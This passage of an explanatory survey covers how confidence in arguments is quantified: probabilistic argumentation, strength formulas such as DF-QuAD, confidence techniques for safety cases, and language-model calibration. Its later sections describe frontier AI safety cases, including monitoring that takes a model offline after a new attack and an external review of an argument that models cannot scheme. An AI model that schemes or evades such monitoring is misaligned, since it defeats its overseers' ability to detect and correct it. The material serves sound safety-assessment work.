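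The input probabilities may also be poorly known. *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) represents each one by a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value from 0 to 1 is. For example, one witness may have been right 7 times out of 10 and another 700 times out of 1,000. Both records suggest a probability of about 0.7, but the second witness's curve is much narrower.

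### Probabilities on labellings

A labelling marks each argument in a graph as accepted, rejected or undecided. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (Riveret, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) adds a mark for absent arguments and assigns probabilities to whole labellings. A single system can then represent uncertainty about both which arguments are present and which to accept.

Their example is a program on a distant machine that runs on solar power and a battery. If both fail, the program cannot be running. If there is no news of a failure, a scientist has one argument that the program is running and one that it is not, and these attack each other. She knows that both arguments are present but does not know which to accept. She could assign one probability to the labelling that accepts the first argument and another to the labelling that accepts the second, perhaps based on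 how often the program runs.

A doctor could similarly divide the patient's 0.34 of conflict between cancer, no cancer and undecided, but the attack graph does not determine the shares. She would need further evidence, such as how often patients with conflicting findings turn out to have cancer. Riveret and colleagues also record which arguments are parts of others. An argument cannot be present without its parts, and this rules out some of the errors caused by assuming that arguments are independent.

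### How people judge attacks

Researchers who use attack graphs usually assume that everyone agrees on which arguments attack which. Polberg and Hunter tested this with two written dialogues about flu vaccines, one on whether hospital staff need them and one on whether they are safe for children. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and, after tests of language, attention and comprehension, kept 80 of 156 responses, 40 for each dialogue. These came from 69 people. At each of a dialogue's five stages, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, explained their ratings, and judged whether each statement was a reason for or against earlier ones.

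In the dialogue about hospital staff, no more than half of the participants identified all the intended attacks at any stage, and only 30 per cent did at the last stage. Seven of the 40 did so at every stage. In the other dialogue, one speaker objects that the vaccine contains thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The reply is that children receive a nasal spray and that manufacturers removed thimerosal from it more than 15 years ago. Half of the participants saw this reply as an attack on the objection, but almost a third saw it as support. Some participants who changed their minds during the dialogue took the removal as an admission that thimerosal was harmful.

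These results favour the constellation approach for a program that must predict how an audience will understand a debate, because the audience may not see the intended graph. They are not evidence about whether a medical program should calculate its conclusions this way.

Most participants used at least four levels of agreement, more than the three in Dung's method (accepted, rejected and undecided). They rarely believed both an argument and its attacker, but they often broke the coherence condition. This may be partly because of how the ratings were converted into numbers. Polberg and Hunter counted "agree" as 5/6 and "somewhat disagree" as 2/6. There is nothing odd about agreeing with an attacker and somewhat disagreeing with its target, but these opinions would count as incoherent because the numbers sum to 7/6, which is more than 1.

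The arguments changed few participants' minds. In the dialogue about hospital staff, 75 per cent disagreed at every stage with the claim that staff do not need flu shots, and 17.5 per cent agreed with it at every stage. In the dialogue about children, the few notable changes of opinion mostly followed false statements about mercury, and the later corrections did not reverse those changes.

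## Strength scores that are not probabilities, 2008 to 2026

Probabilities give an attack graph finer verdicts, but calculating them can take a long time. Since 2008, researchers have developed a method that needs less computation. Every argument begins with a starting score, usually from 0 to 1. A formula then raises the score for the argument's supporters and lowers it for its attackers, which gives the argument's strength score. Researchers call the graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, where "bipolar" means that it contains supports as well as attacks.

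The starting score has no fixed meaning. *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) reports that it has stood for the votes an argument received in an online debate, prior trust in the argument's source, and a parameter of a neural network. In some recent systems, a language model supplies the score.

### The DF-QuAD formulas

Rago, Toni and colleagues, in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*, proposed one of the most popular formulas, DF-QuAD, in 2016 to help people with complicated decisions. If an argument's supporters have strengths s₁ to sₙ and its attackers have strengths a₁ to aₘ, the combined support S and combined attack A are

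S = 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₙ) and A = 1 − (1 − a₁) × … × (1 − aₘ),

or 0 if there are no arguments on that side. With t for the starting score, the final strength is

t + (1 − t)(S − A) if S is at least A, and t − t(A − S) if A is greater.

In the patient example, the claim "cancer" starts with a score of 0.5. The two arguments for it combine to S = 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the blood test gives A = 0.4, which is 0.45 less than S. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725.

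For two supporters, S equals s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂, the form used in *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). MYCIN combined favourable evidence with the same formula, and the original MYCIN also subtracted the unfavourable total from the favourable one, as DF-QuAD does.

DF-QuAD can represent undercutting, because an attacker can target a single argument instead of the claim. Suppose an argument that the patient was dieting, with strength 0.9, attacks the argument from weight loss. The strength of the weight-loss argument falls from 0.7 to 0.07, and that of the claim falls from 0.725 to 0.57.

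### Rival formulas

Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, showed that the known formulas for such graphs all work in two steps. The first combines the attackers and supporters into one number, and the second uses that number to adjust the starting score. DF-QuAD's main rivals replace its products with a plain sum,

x = total strength of supporters − total strength of attackers,

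which is 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.8 for the patient. They differ in the second step:

- Nico Potyka's quadratic energy model calculates E = x²/(1 + x²). The strength is t + (1 − t)E if x is positive and t − tE if it is negative.
- Leila Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim's Euler-based rule gives 1 − (1 − t²)/(1 + t × eˣ).
- The MLP-based rule, named after the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, converts t to odds, multiplies them by eˣ and converts the result back.

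The last row of the table shows what Bayes' rule gives if the starting score is a probability and the labels are certainty factors, with a combined likelihood ratio of 4.

| Rule | Starting score 0.5 | Starting score 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.725 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.695 | 0.42 |
| Euler-based | 0.645 | 0.10 |
| MLP-based | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The four rules roughly agree when the starting score is 0.5, but they differ greatly when it is 0.05, the share of patients with cancer in the general practice described earlier. At 0.05, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy give more than twice the Bayesian figure.

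The rules can also disagree when the starting score is 0.5. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, describe a claim with one attacker of strength 0.9 and two supporters of strength 0.1 and 0.2. Its strength is 0.19 by DF-QuAD, 0.37 by quadratic energy and 0.41 by the Euler-based rule. (They report 0.62 for the MLP-based rule, but their formula gives 0.35.)

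### Properties that justify a formula

No data determine which formula is right, so researchers usually defend a formula by its properties. In *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?*, Baroni, Rago and Toni (2018) collected 29 properties from earlier work, sorted them into 11 groups, and showed that two principles, balance and monotonicity, imply all 11. The table also lists two other common requirements.

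| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Balance | Equally strong attackers and supporters leave the starting score unchanged, and a stronger side never moves it the wrong way |
| Monotonicity | Raising the starting score, strengthening a supporter or weakening an attacker never lowers the strength |
| Duality | Attackers push the score towards 0 in the same way as supporters push it towards 1 |
| Open-mindedness | Enough attackers or supporters can bring the strength as close as we like to 0 or 1 |

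The Euler-based rule violates open-mindedness because an argument's strength never falls below the square of its starting score. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, tested the rule on an argument with a starting score of 0.9 and attackers of the same strength. One attacker lowers the argument's strength to 0.86, but a hundred cannot lower it below 0.81. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers it to 0.50 and ten lower it to 0.01.

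DF-QuAD has a similar limit when there are arguments on both sides. However many arguments for cancer a doctor adds, S cannot exceed 1, so while the blood test keeps A at 0.4, the claim cannot rise above 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Even a biopsy of strength 1 would only bring it to 0.8, whereas in the logic of argumentation a conclusive argument settles the matter. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (Spieler, Potyka and Staab, 2021) lists DF-QuAD as failing open-mindedness. Potyka had counted it as open-minded in 2018 under a weaker definition, which requires only that the second step of the calculation can reach 0 and 1.

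Monotonicity also has a strict version, in which strengthening a supporter must raise the claim's score unless that score is already at its limit. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy satisfy balance, duality and ordinary monotonicity, but that only quadratic energy satisfies the strict version. In an example from Alfano and colleagues, a claim has two attackers and one supporter, all of strength 1. DF-QuAD gives a combined support S and a combined attack A of 1 each, so the second attacker has no effect and the claim keeps its starting score.

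Some of the intuitions behind these comparisons conflict with probability theory. Alfano and colleagues object that the MLP-based rule never lowers a starting score of 1, but no evidence can lower a probability of 1 either. They also object that quadratic energy gives the same result for two attackers as for 102 attackers and 100 supporters of equal strength, although the second case is almost evenly balanced. Bayes' rule also gives the same result in both cases if the findings are independent and each multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor. Their own formulas move the score back towards its starting value as the two sides grow. That may match how people judge a debate, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as probabilities.

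### Graphs with cycles

In a graph without cycles, a program can calculate the strengths in one pass, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters. In a graph with cycles, it has to update all the scores repeatedly until they stop changing. Suppose the patient's arguments from weight loss and the blood test attack each other. DF-QuAD then requires

weight loss = 0.7 × (1 − blood test) and blood test = 0.4 × (1 − weight loss),

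and the scores settle at 0.58 and 0.17. Dempster's rule gives the same figures as the degrees of support for cancer and its absence from these two arguments. The match holds for any two arguments that attack each other and have no other neighbours. It fails if the argument from age joins the conflict.

Sometimes the scores never settle. In one of Potyka's examples, two arguments start with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. Under DF-QuAD, the first argument's score goes from 0.9 to 0.18, 0.96, 0.06 and 0.99, and keeps swinging between values near 0 and 1. Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that no rule based on plain sums settles on every graph. The Euler-based rule always settles if no argument has more than four attackers and supporters in total, but their guarantee for quadratic energy applies only if no argument has more than one.

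One remedy is to limit how far neighbours can move a score, but this loses open-mindedness. For example, an Euler-based rule that uses only the strongest attacker and supporter always settles, but it can never move a score by more than 0.25. Potyka prefers to update the scores in smaller steps. If each update moves them only halfway towards the values the formula gives, his example settles at 0.64 and 0.36. He knew of no graph on which the scores fail to settle when the steps are sufficiently small, but he had no proof that they always settle.

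A score that no longer changes with repeated updating is only a solution to the equations. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses such scores to review AI-written descriptions of data, points out that repeated updating adds no evidence and that a stable score need not be calibrated.

### What does 0.725 mean?

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) suggests thinking of an argument's final strength as its "credence or importance". These differ, since a claim can be important but improbable. If strength is credence, it should obey the laws of probability, but the method does not ensure this. Suppose that cancer, an ulcer and dieting are the only possible explanations of a patient's weight loss, and that each has a starting score of 1/3 and one supporter of strength 0.5. DF-QuAD gives each explanation a strength of 2/3, so the three sum to 2.

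Duality ensures that the strengths of a claim and its negation sum to 1 if their starting scores do and each argument that supports one attacks the other. DF-QuAD satisfies duality and gives "cancer" a strength of 0.725 and "no cancer" 0.275. The Euler-based rule lacks duality and gives them 0.645 and 0.39, which sum to 1.035.

DF-QuAD scores are probabilities in some special cases. If a graph is a tree that contains only attacks, and the starting scores are independent probabilities that the arguments are present, the final strengths equal the probabilities of acceptance in the constellation approach. The patient's 0.725 also has a probabilistic interpretation. If the labels are the chances that her arguments hold, the probabilities are, as before, 0.51 for arguments on the side of cancer alone, 0.06 for the blood test alone, and 0.43 for a conflict or no arguments. Dividing the 0.43 equally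 between cancer and no cancer gives

0.51 + 0.43/2 = 0.725.

DF-QuAD treats a conflict as if there were no arguments, whereas Dempster's rule discards the conflict. This interpretation works only when the starting score is 0.5 or all the arguments are on one side.

The MLP-based rule has the same form as Bayes' rule. It gives the correct posterior probability if the starting score is a prior probability, each argument's strength is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio (or of the inverse ratio, for an attacker), and the usual independence assumptions hold. But since strengths cannot exceed 1, no single argument can multiply the odds by more than about 2.7. Weight loss had a likelihood ratio of 8 in the general practice, so its strength would have to be 2.1.

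The starting scores could also come from comparisons. *ART* (2026), a system that checks claims, uses a judge model to score each argument separately. Partly because the judge may use its scale inconsistently, the system also compares arguments in pairs and adjusts their scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that one argument beats another. Those probabilities have a clear meaning, but they measure the chance that an argument wins a comparison, not that its claim is true.

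### The threshold of 0.5

Programs that check claims often turn a claim's strength into a verdict. Ng and colleagues call a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5. In one version of their system, every claim starts at 0.5, so the verdict depends only on whether the combined support is at least as strong as the combined attack. This is a reasonable way to decide a debate, but it doesn't account for how probable the claim was beforehand. It also labels a claim true when there are no arguments about it.

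The verdict can also depend on the formula. Munro and colleagues describe a claim with a starting score of 0.5, supporters of strength 0.8 and 0.2, and attackers of strength 0.9 and 0.1. Each side's strengths sum to 1, so quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule leave the score at 0.5. DF-QuAD lowers it to 0.47, because its products give a higher total to the side with the strongest single argument. Under the threshold of Ng and colleagues, the claim is therefore true by the first two rules and false by DF-QuAD. The balance principle of Baroni and colleagues cannot settle the disagreement, because it compares the two sides argument by argument, and neither side is stronger in every comparison.

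The threshold also fits poorly with how the rules treat weak arguments. Under all four rules, only an argument of strength 0 has no effect, so a claim that the program rejects at 0.3 still supports whatever depends on it. Under DF-QuAD, twenty supporters of strength 0.1 each raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.94 in total. *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2016) therefore calls one half a more convincing neutral value on a scale from 0 to 1.

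In medicine, the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A doctor might order a scan for a patient with a 5 per cent chance of cancer but want near certainty before operating. Budán and colleagues therefore let users set the threshold for their own field. However, weighing the harm of acting unnecessarily against the harm of failing to act when needed requires a probability, which a strength score does not generally provide.

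### Scores for explaining and ranking

One can reply that the scores are meant to help people examine a decision. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web program that displays a claim as a tree of arguments with their scores. Users who disagree can change a starting score with a slider or add an argument, and the program recalculates the result. They can also choose between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule.

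For this use, the scores mainly need to change in the right direction. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) proves that under DF-QuAD, raising the starting score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the starting score of an argument against it never increases that strength. The reply is convincing as far as explanation goes, but the program labels its numbers "confidence", which encourages users to read 0.725 as a 72.5 per cent chance.

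The case for using the scores to rank claims is weaker, because the order can depend on the formula. A claim with a score of 0.49 and no arguments about it ranks above Munro and colleagues' example under DF-QuAD and below it under the other two rules. Aurisicchio, Baroni and colleagues consider the search for a "universally best" method of decision support ill-posed. They recommend comparing the methods' results and also checking each method's assumptions against how experts in the field think.

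### A test against known outcomes

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested strength scores on 2,186 yes-or-no questions about real debates, such as which side won or whether a reply changed someone's mind. They compared an existing system, ArgLLM, with their own, in which a language model argues from the viewpoint of each speaker. Both systems use versions of DF-QuAD. In the full version of their system, a second model, designed to give probabilities for fixed answers, supplied the claim's starting score.

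| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language model asked directly | 74.4% |
| ArgLLM, starting score 0.5 | 64.6% |
| New system, starting score 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Second model asked directly | 77.0% |
| New system, starting score from the second model | 78.4% |

With a neutral starting score, the new system did about as well as asking the model directly, while ArgLLM did much worse. Most of the accuracy in the best result came from the second model, since the arguments added only 1.4 percentage points, or about 31 correct answers. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 0.8, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies similar formulas to online discussions, likewise calls the choice of starting scores critical and underexplored.

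The formula itself added some accuracy. When Han and colleagues gave the language model the same arguments, scores and links and let it decide the answer, it was right 75.1 per cent of the time, against 78.4 per cent for the formula. But the formula's verdicts could be close. In a debate about drugs in sport, the correct verdict depended on two rebuttals that raised the claim's score from 0.49 to 0.53.

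These results measure the accuracy of the verdicts, but not whether claims with a strength near 0.7 are true about 70 per cent of the time. One could check this the way Judson and colleagues checked Derek's labels.

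## Confidence in safety arguments, 2007 to 2026

Safety engineers also build trees of claims and need to know how far to trust the claim at the top. An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the 1970s a British committee found that prescribing specific precautions encouraged compliance without thought, so Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. Safety cases have since spread to offshore oil, railways, defence and some medical devices.

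The top claim, such as "the train is safe", usually divides into subclaims, perhaps one for each hazard. Evidence such as test results supports these subclaims. A large safety case may have thousands of steps, and a regulator must decide whether the whole argument is strong enough to let the system into service.

### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

In 2007 Bev Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to study how much confidence a second kind of evidence adds to a safety argument. Other researchers have proposed general techniques for calculating confidence in a whole case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report that became a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined the twelve they could find through web searches, alerts and chains of references.

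Five of the techniques use Bayesian networks, with a node for each claim or source of doubt. Six use belief functions or related methods such as subjective logic. In these six, an analyst typically rates how far each piece of evidence supports its claim and how far it falls short, and a program combines the ratings step by step up to the top claim.

The twelfth technique, by Shuichiro Yamamoto, has the simplest formula. It rates claims from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"), and the rating of a claim is the weighted average of the ratings of its subclaims:

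r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ, where the weights sum to 1.

Suppose a train's safety depends equally on its brakes, signals and doors, which are rated 2, 2 and −1. The train's rating is the average, (2 + 2 − 1)/3 = 1, or "satisfied", although its doors are unsatisfactory.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway reproduced the techniques' published examples and then changed them, keeping the original weights and rules where possible so that nobody could blame the results on misuse. They obtained implausible results from nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that did not lend itself to variation.

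In six techniques, good evidence about some hazards could hide missing or contrary evidence about another. The table shows the result for a belief-function technique by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues. The claim is that engineers have dealt with every hazard, and the contrary evidence is a verification result that counts heavily against one subclaim.

| Version of the argument | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
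|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, no bad evidence | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 21 hazards, bad evidence about one | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The same, with 19 other hazards listed as one | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The technique accepts the argument in the second row and rejects it in the third, although the system and the evidence are the same. Nineteen well-controlled hazards outweigh one uncontrolled hazard, but controlling the nineteen would not prevent the accident that the other could cause.

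Another technique uses a Bayesian network to assess safety from a list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in the list's completeness from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, confidence in the system's safety rose only from 86 to 90 per cent. A third technique treats the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it could not distinguish a system whose worst failure is very rare from one whose worst failure is its most common, although the second poses about a million times the risk.

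The evidence in favour of the techniques was thin. The developers of one tested it on 31 master's students and found that its results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as those judgements varied when repeated. This is encouraging, but the developers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this shows only their opinion.

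A counterexample shows that a technique can fail but does not show how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique could still be useful but put the burden of proof on its developers. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

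### Four separate assessments

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby suspect that the earlier techniques failed because they used one calculation both to check whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) divides the work into four parts.

**Logical soundness** comes first. Fox's arguments could support a claim without proving it, but Assurance 2.0 requires the subclaims of each step to guarantee the claim above them. Bloomfield and Rushby think a step that only supports its conclusion has a gap that could hide a safety flaw. A side-claim states whatever else the step needs, for instance that the list of hazards is complete. The premises still come from fallible evidence, so assessors also judge how much each piece adds. One measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as in Henrion's ledger.

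Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use invented figures for software testing to show that a claim can be highly probable even when the evidence for it is weak. In their example, a program has a 98.5 per cent probability of being correct before testing and 99.5 per cent after it passes. The tests are weak evidence because about a third of incorrect programs would also pass.

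In **the search for defeaters**, assessors look for reasons to doubt the argument. A defeater can rebut a claim or undercut a step. Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects and everything above that claim count as unsupported, however much other evidence there is. Assessors may refute the defeater with a further argument. If the defeater proves correct, the engineers must change the system or the argument, unless the flaw is insignificant.

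**Residual risks** are the doubts that remain. Assessors may accept a doubt if its likelihood and worst consequences together are small enough, but they must also consider the number of such doubts. For example, ten minor warnings from a program that checks code might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

**Probabilistic assessment** begins only after the argument has been judged sound. The 2024 paper offered two rules: multiplying the confidence in the subclaims or adding the doubts about them. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew both for general use, because neither rule depends on why a claim has several subclaims. In their newer method, the choice of rule is based on how the subclaims are related. The table applies five rules to subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

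| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50, 30 and 20 per cent) | Weighted average | 0.865 |
| All address the same doubts, and one covers everything the others do | Highest confidence | 0.9 |
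| All address the same doubts independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The last rule is MYCIN's formula for favourable evidence, and the one before it is the rule of possibility theory. The same three inputs give results from 0.55 to 0.997 depending on the rule, so an assessor's view of how the subclaims are related can matter more than the inputs.

This is one reason not to rely on a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the absolute values "carry little significance". They use the numbers to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more evidence would be worth its cost.

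The newer method can also produce an odd result, in which extra evidence lowers the calculated confidence. Suppose that testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and that an automated analysis of the code gives 90 per cent. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that is 90 per cent, the result is just under 90 per cent, less than from testing alone. But the tests are no less convincing if the side-claim is false, so the true figure should be at least 95 per cent.

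### A reply to the counterexamples

Bloomfield and Rushby test their own method, which was not among the twelve, against the counterexamples. If one subclaim out of twenty has very low confidence, assessors will not accept it as true, so the argument is unsound and fails before anyone calculates an average. Assessors will also reject a list of hazards that is almost certainly incomplete. When confidence in the list is 85 per cent, their method gives 76.5 per cent confidence in safety, compared with 89 per cent from the Bayesian network.

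The reply deals with the extreme cases, but it relies on people to notice unsound steps. Assessors judge soundness as yes or no, so the outcome depends heavily on how much doubt they accept in a subclaim before rejecting it. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with derivations and worked examples, but not with the evidence from practice that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about the way an analyst divides up the hazards. If two subclaims have confidence 95 and 50 per cent, the plain average is 72.5 per cent. Replacing the first with ten smaller subclaims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this example contrived, because a good argument divides naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. Their weighted average is a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5 per cent if the ten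 new subclaims share the weight of the one they replaced. The analyst then has to estimate how much of the risk each hazard contributes.

### Seven days to take a model offline

Safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are newer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not yet exist, so part of the template relies on a quick response. It claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

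- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five more days.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of finding that the safety case no longer holds.

As an illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for these subclaims given their evidence, with further probabilities for the side-claims. Multiplying all the figures gave about 0.2 for the seven-day claim. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to 0. For either rule to give 95 per cent, each of the seven parts of this small fragment would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such figures for uncertain future events, and a complete safety case would have many more parts.

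These results come from assumed inputs, so they do not measure any model's safety. The low total may also partly reflect the rules. Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example and concluded that multiplication is exactly right if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. However, the product is the probability of meeting all three deadlines, and the probability of meeting the overall seven-day limit could be higher. For example, a developer that took two days to detect an attack and three to update the safety case would still meet that limit.

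The template also has a defeater that matters more than the arithmetic. Monitoring may well miss new attacks for more than a day, because attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices. Under Assurance 2.0, this doubt would leave the top claim unsupported until someone resolved it. Barrett and colleagues treated the doubt as minor only so they could continue the exercise.

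### Probabilities from a panel of language models

Some inputs are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model within a day. For these, Barrett and colleagues proposed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Their fifty experts were copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini in forty roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds ended when the estimates were close together, or after the fifth round.

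On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the human forecasters. This is limited support for using the panel in a safety case. Good calibration doesn't show that a panel can tell likely events from unlikely ones, and few forecasting questions resemble a developer's decision to shut down its own product. The fifty copies also had the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent experts. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the models with human forecasters.

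They had doubts about the numbers but found that trying to produce them improved the safety case. The estimates can help a developer decide which doubts to investigate first, for example those most likely to prove correct and easiest to check. They also recommend that outsiders search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. In early 2025 they knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI.

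### Practice in 2026

A forum post, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, describes much of the work on frontier AI safety cases as "sketches", or outlines of possible cases. Google DeepMind has published an argument that its models lack the abilities needed for scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to check the argument's logic, search for counterclaims and weigh the evidence. They also measured how much the evidence about stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) should change belief in the claim.

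Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme. They report that frontier developers do not provide model safety cases that such a customer could build on.

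The top claim of a safety case can itself state a probability, such as a limit on the risk of harm, but assessors still need confidence in the argument for it. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the two as follows:

overall risk = p × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − p) × (risk if it is wrong),

where p is the probability that the argument is right. In an invented example, a company's argument supports a risk of 1 in 10,000, its assessors are 95 per cent confident in the argument, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,700, nearly six times the figure in the argument, and most of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

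Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. They propose requiring whoever approves a system to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

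## Language models that score arguments, 2022 to 2026

MYCIN's builders had to ask specialists for every rule and certainty factor. A language model can write and score arguments about almost any claim. The value of combining those scores depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

### What a model's confidence can be

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program can measure the model's confidence from these probabilities or from the text.

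| Measure | How a program obtains it |
|---|---|
| Token probability | It reads the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or asks whether the answer is true and reads the probability of "True" |
| Agreement | It asks the same question several times and counts how many answers match |
| Stated number | It asks the model for its confidence from 0 to 100 |
| Stated phrase | It takes a phrase such as "very likely" from the answer |

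These measures can give different results for one answer. The probability of the words depends partly on style, because "cancer" and "a malignant tumour" split the probability of a single diagnosis. Asking the model whether the answer is true avoids this problem. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested two small models on science questions and found that this method gave more accurate confidence than the average probability of the words. Agreement among a model's answers shows only that the model is consistent, because it may make the same mistake every time. A confidence number that the model states is generated text, so it can change with the wording of the request. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which the model sees its full answer before giving the number.

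According to *Certainty robustness* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that sufficiently large models could partly predict whether their answers were right. Later studies disagreed about the best measure of a model's confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites a 2023 study that favoured confidence the model states as a number, a 2024 study that favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and another from 2024 that favoured agreement between answers. The paper also shows that the ranking of these measures can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

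### Calibration of recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the probabilities that 15 models stated for their answers to 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875.

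Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 0.103 each (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so this comparison favours the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent confidence every time. The volunteer answered only 70.5 per cent correctly and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5 per cent. The volunteer therefore gained much more than Gemini from varying the stated confidence, although one person is a small sample.

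*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In one task, the models estimated the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the estimate was close. When "close" meant within one year, they stated 34 per cent on average, but the true chance, taken from life tables, was under 10 per cent. Across all versions of the task, models designed to reason at length before answering were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. The results on hard tasks matter most for scoring arguments, because people usually want arguments about claims that are difficult to judge.

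Evidence on the other measures comes mostly from smaller models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three measures for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated numbers and 0.19 for the probability of "True". With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On competition mathematics, the program could extract a stated number in only 3 of 50 cases. No measure was reliable enough to be used on its own for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

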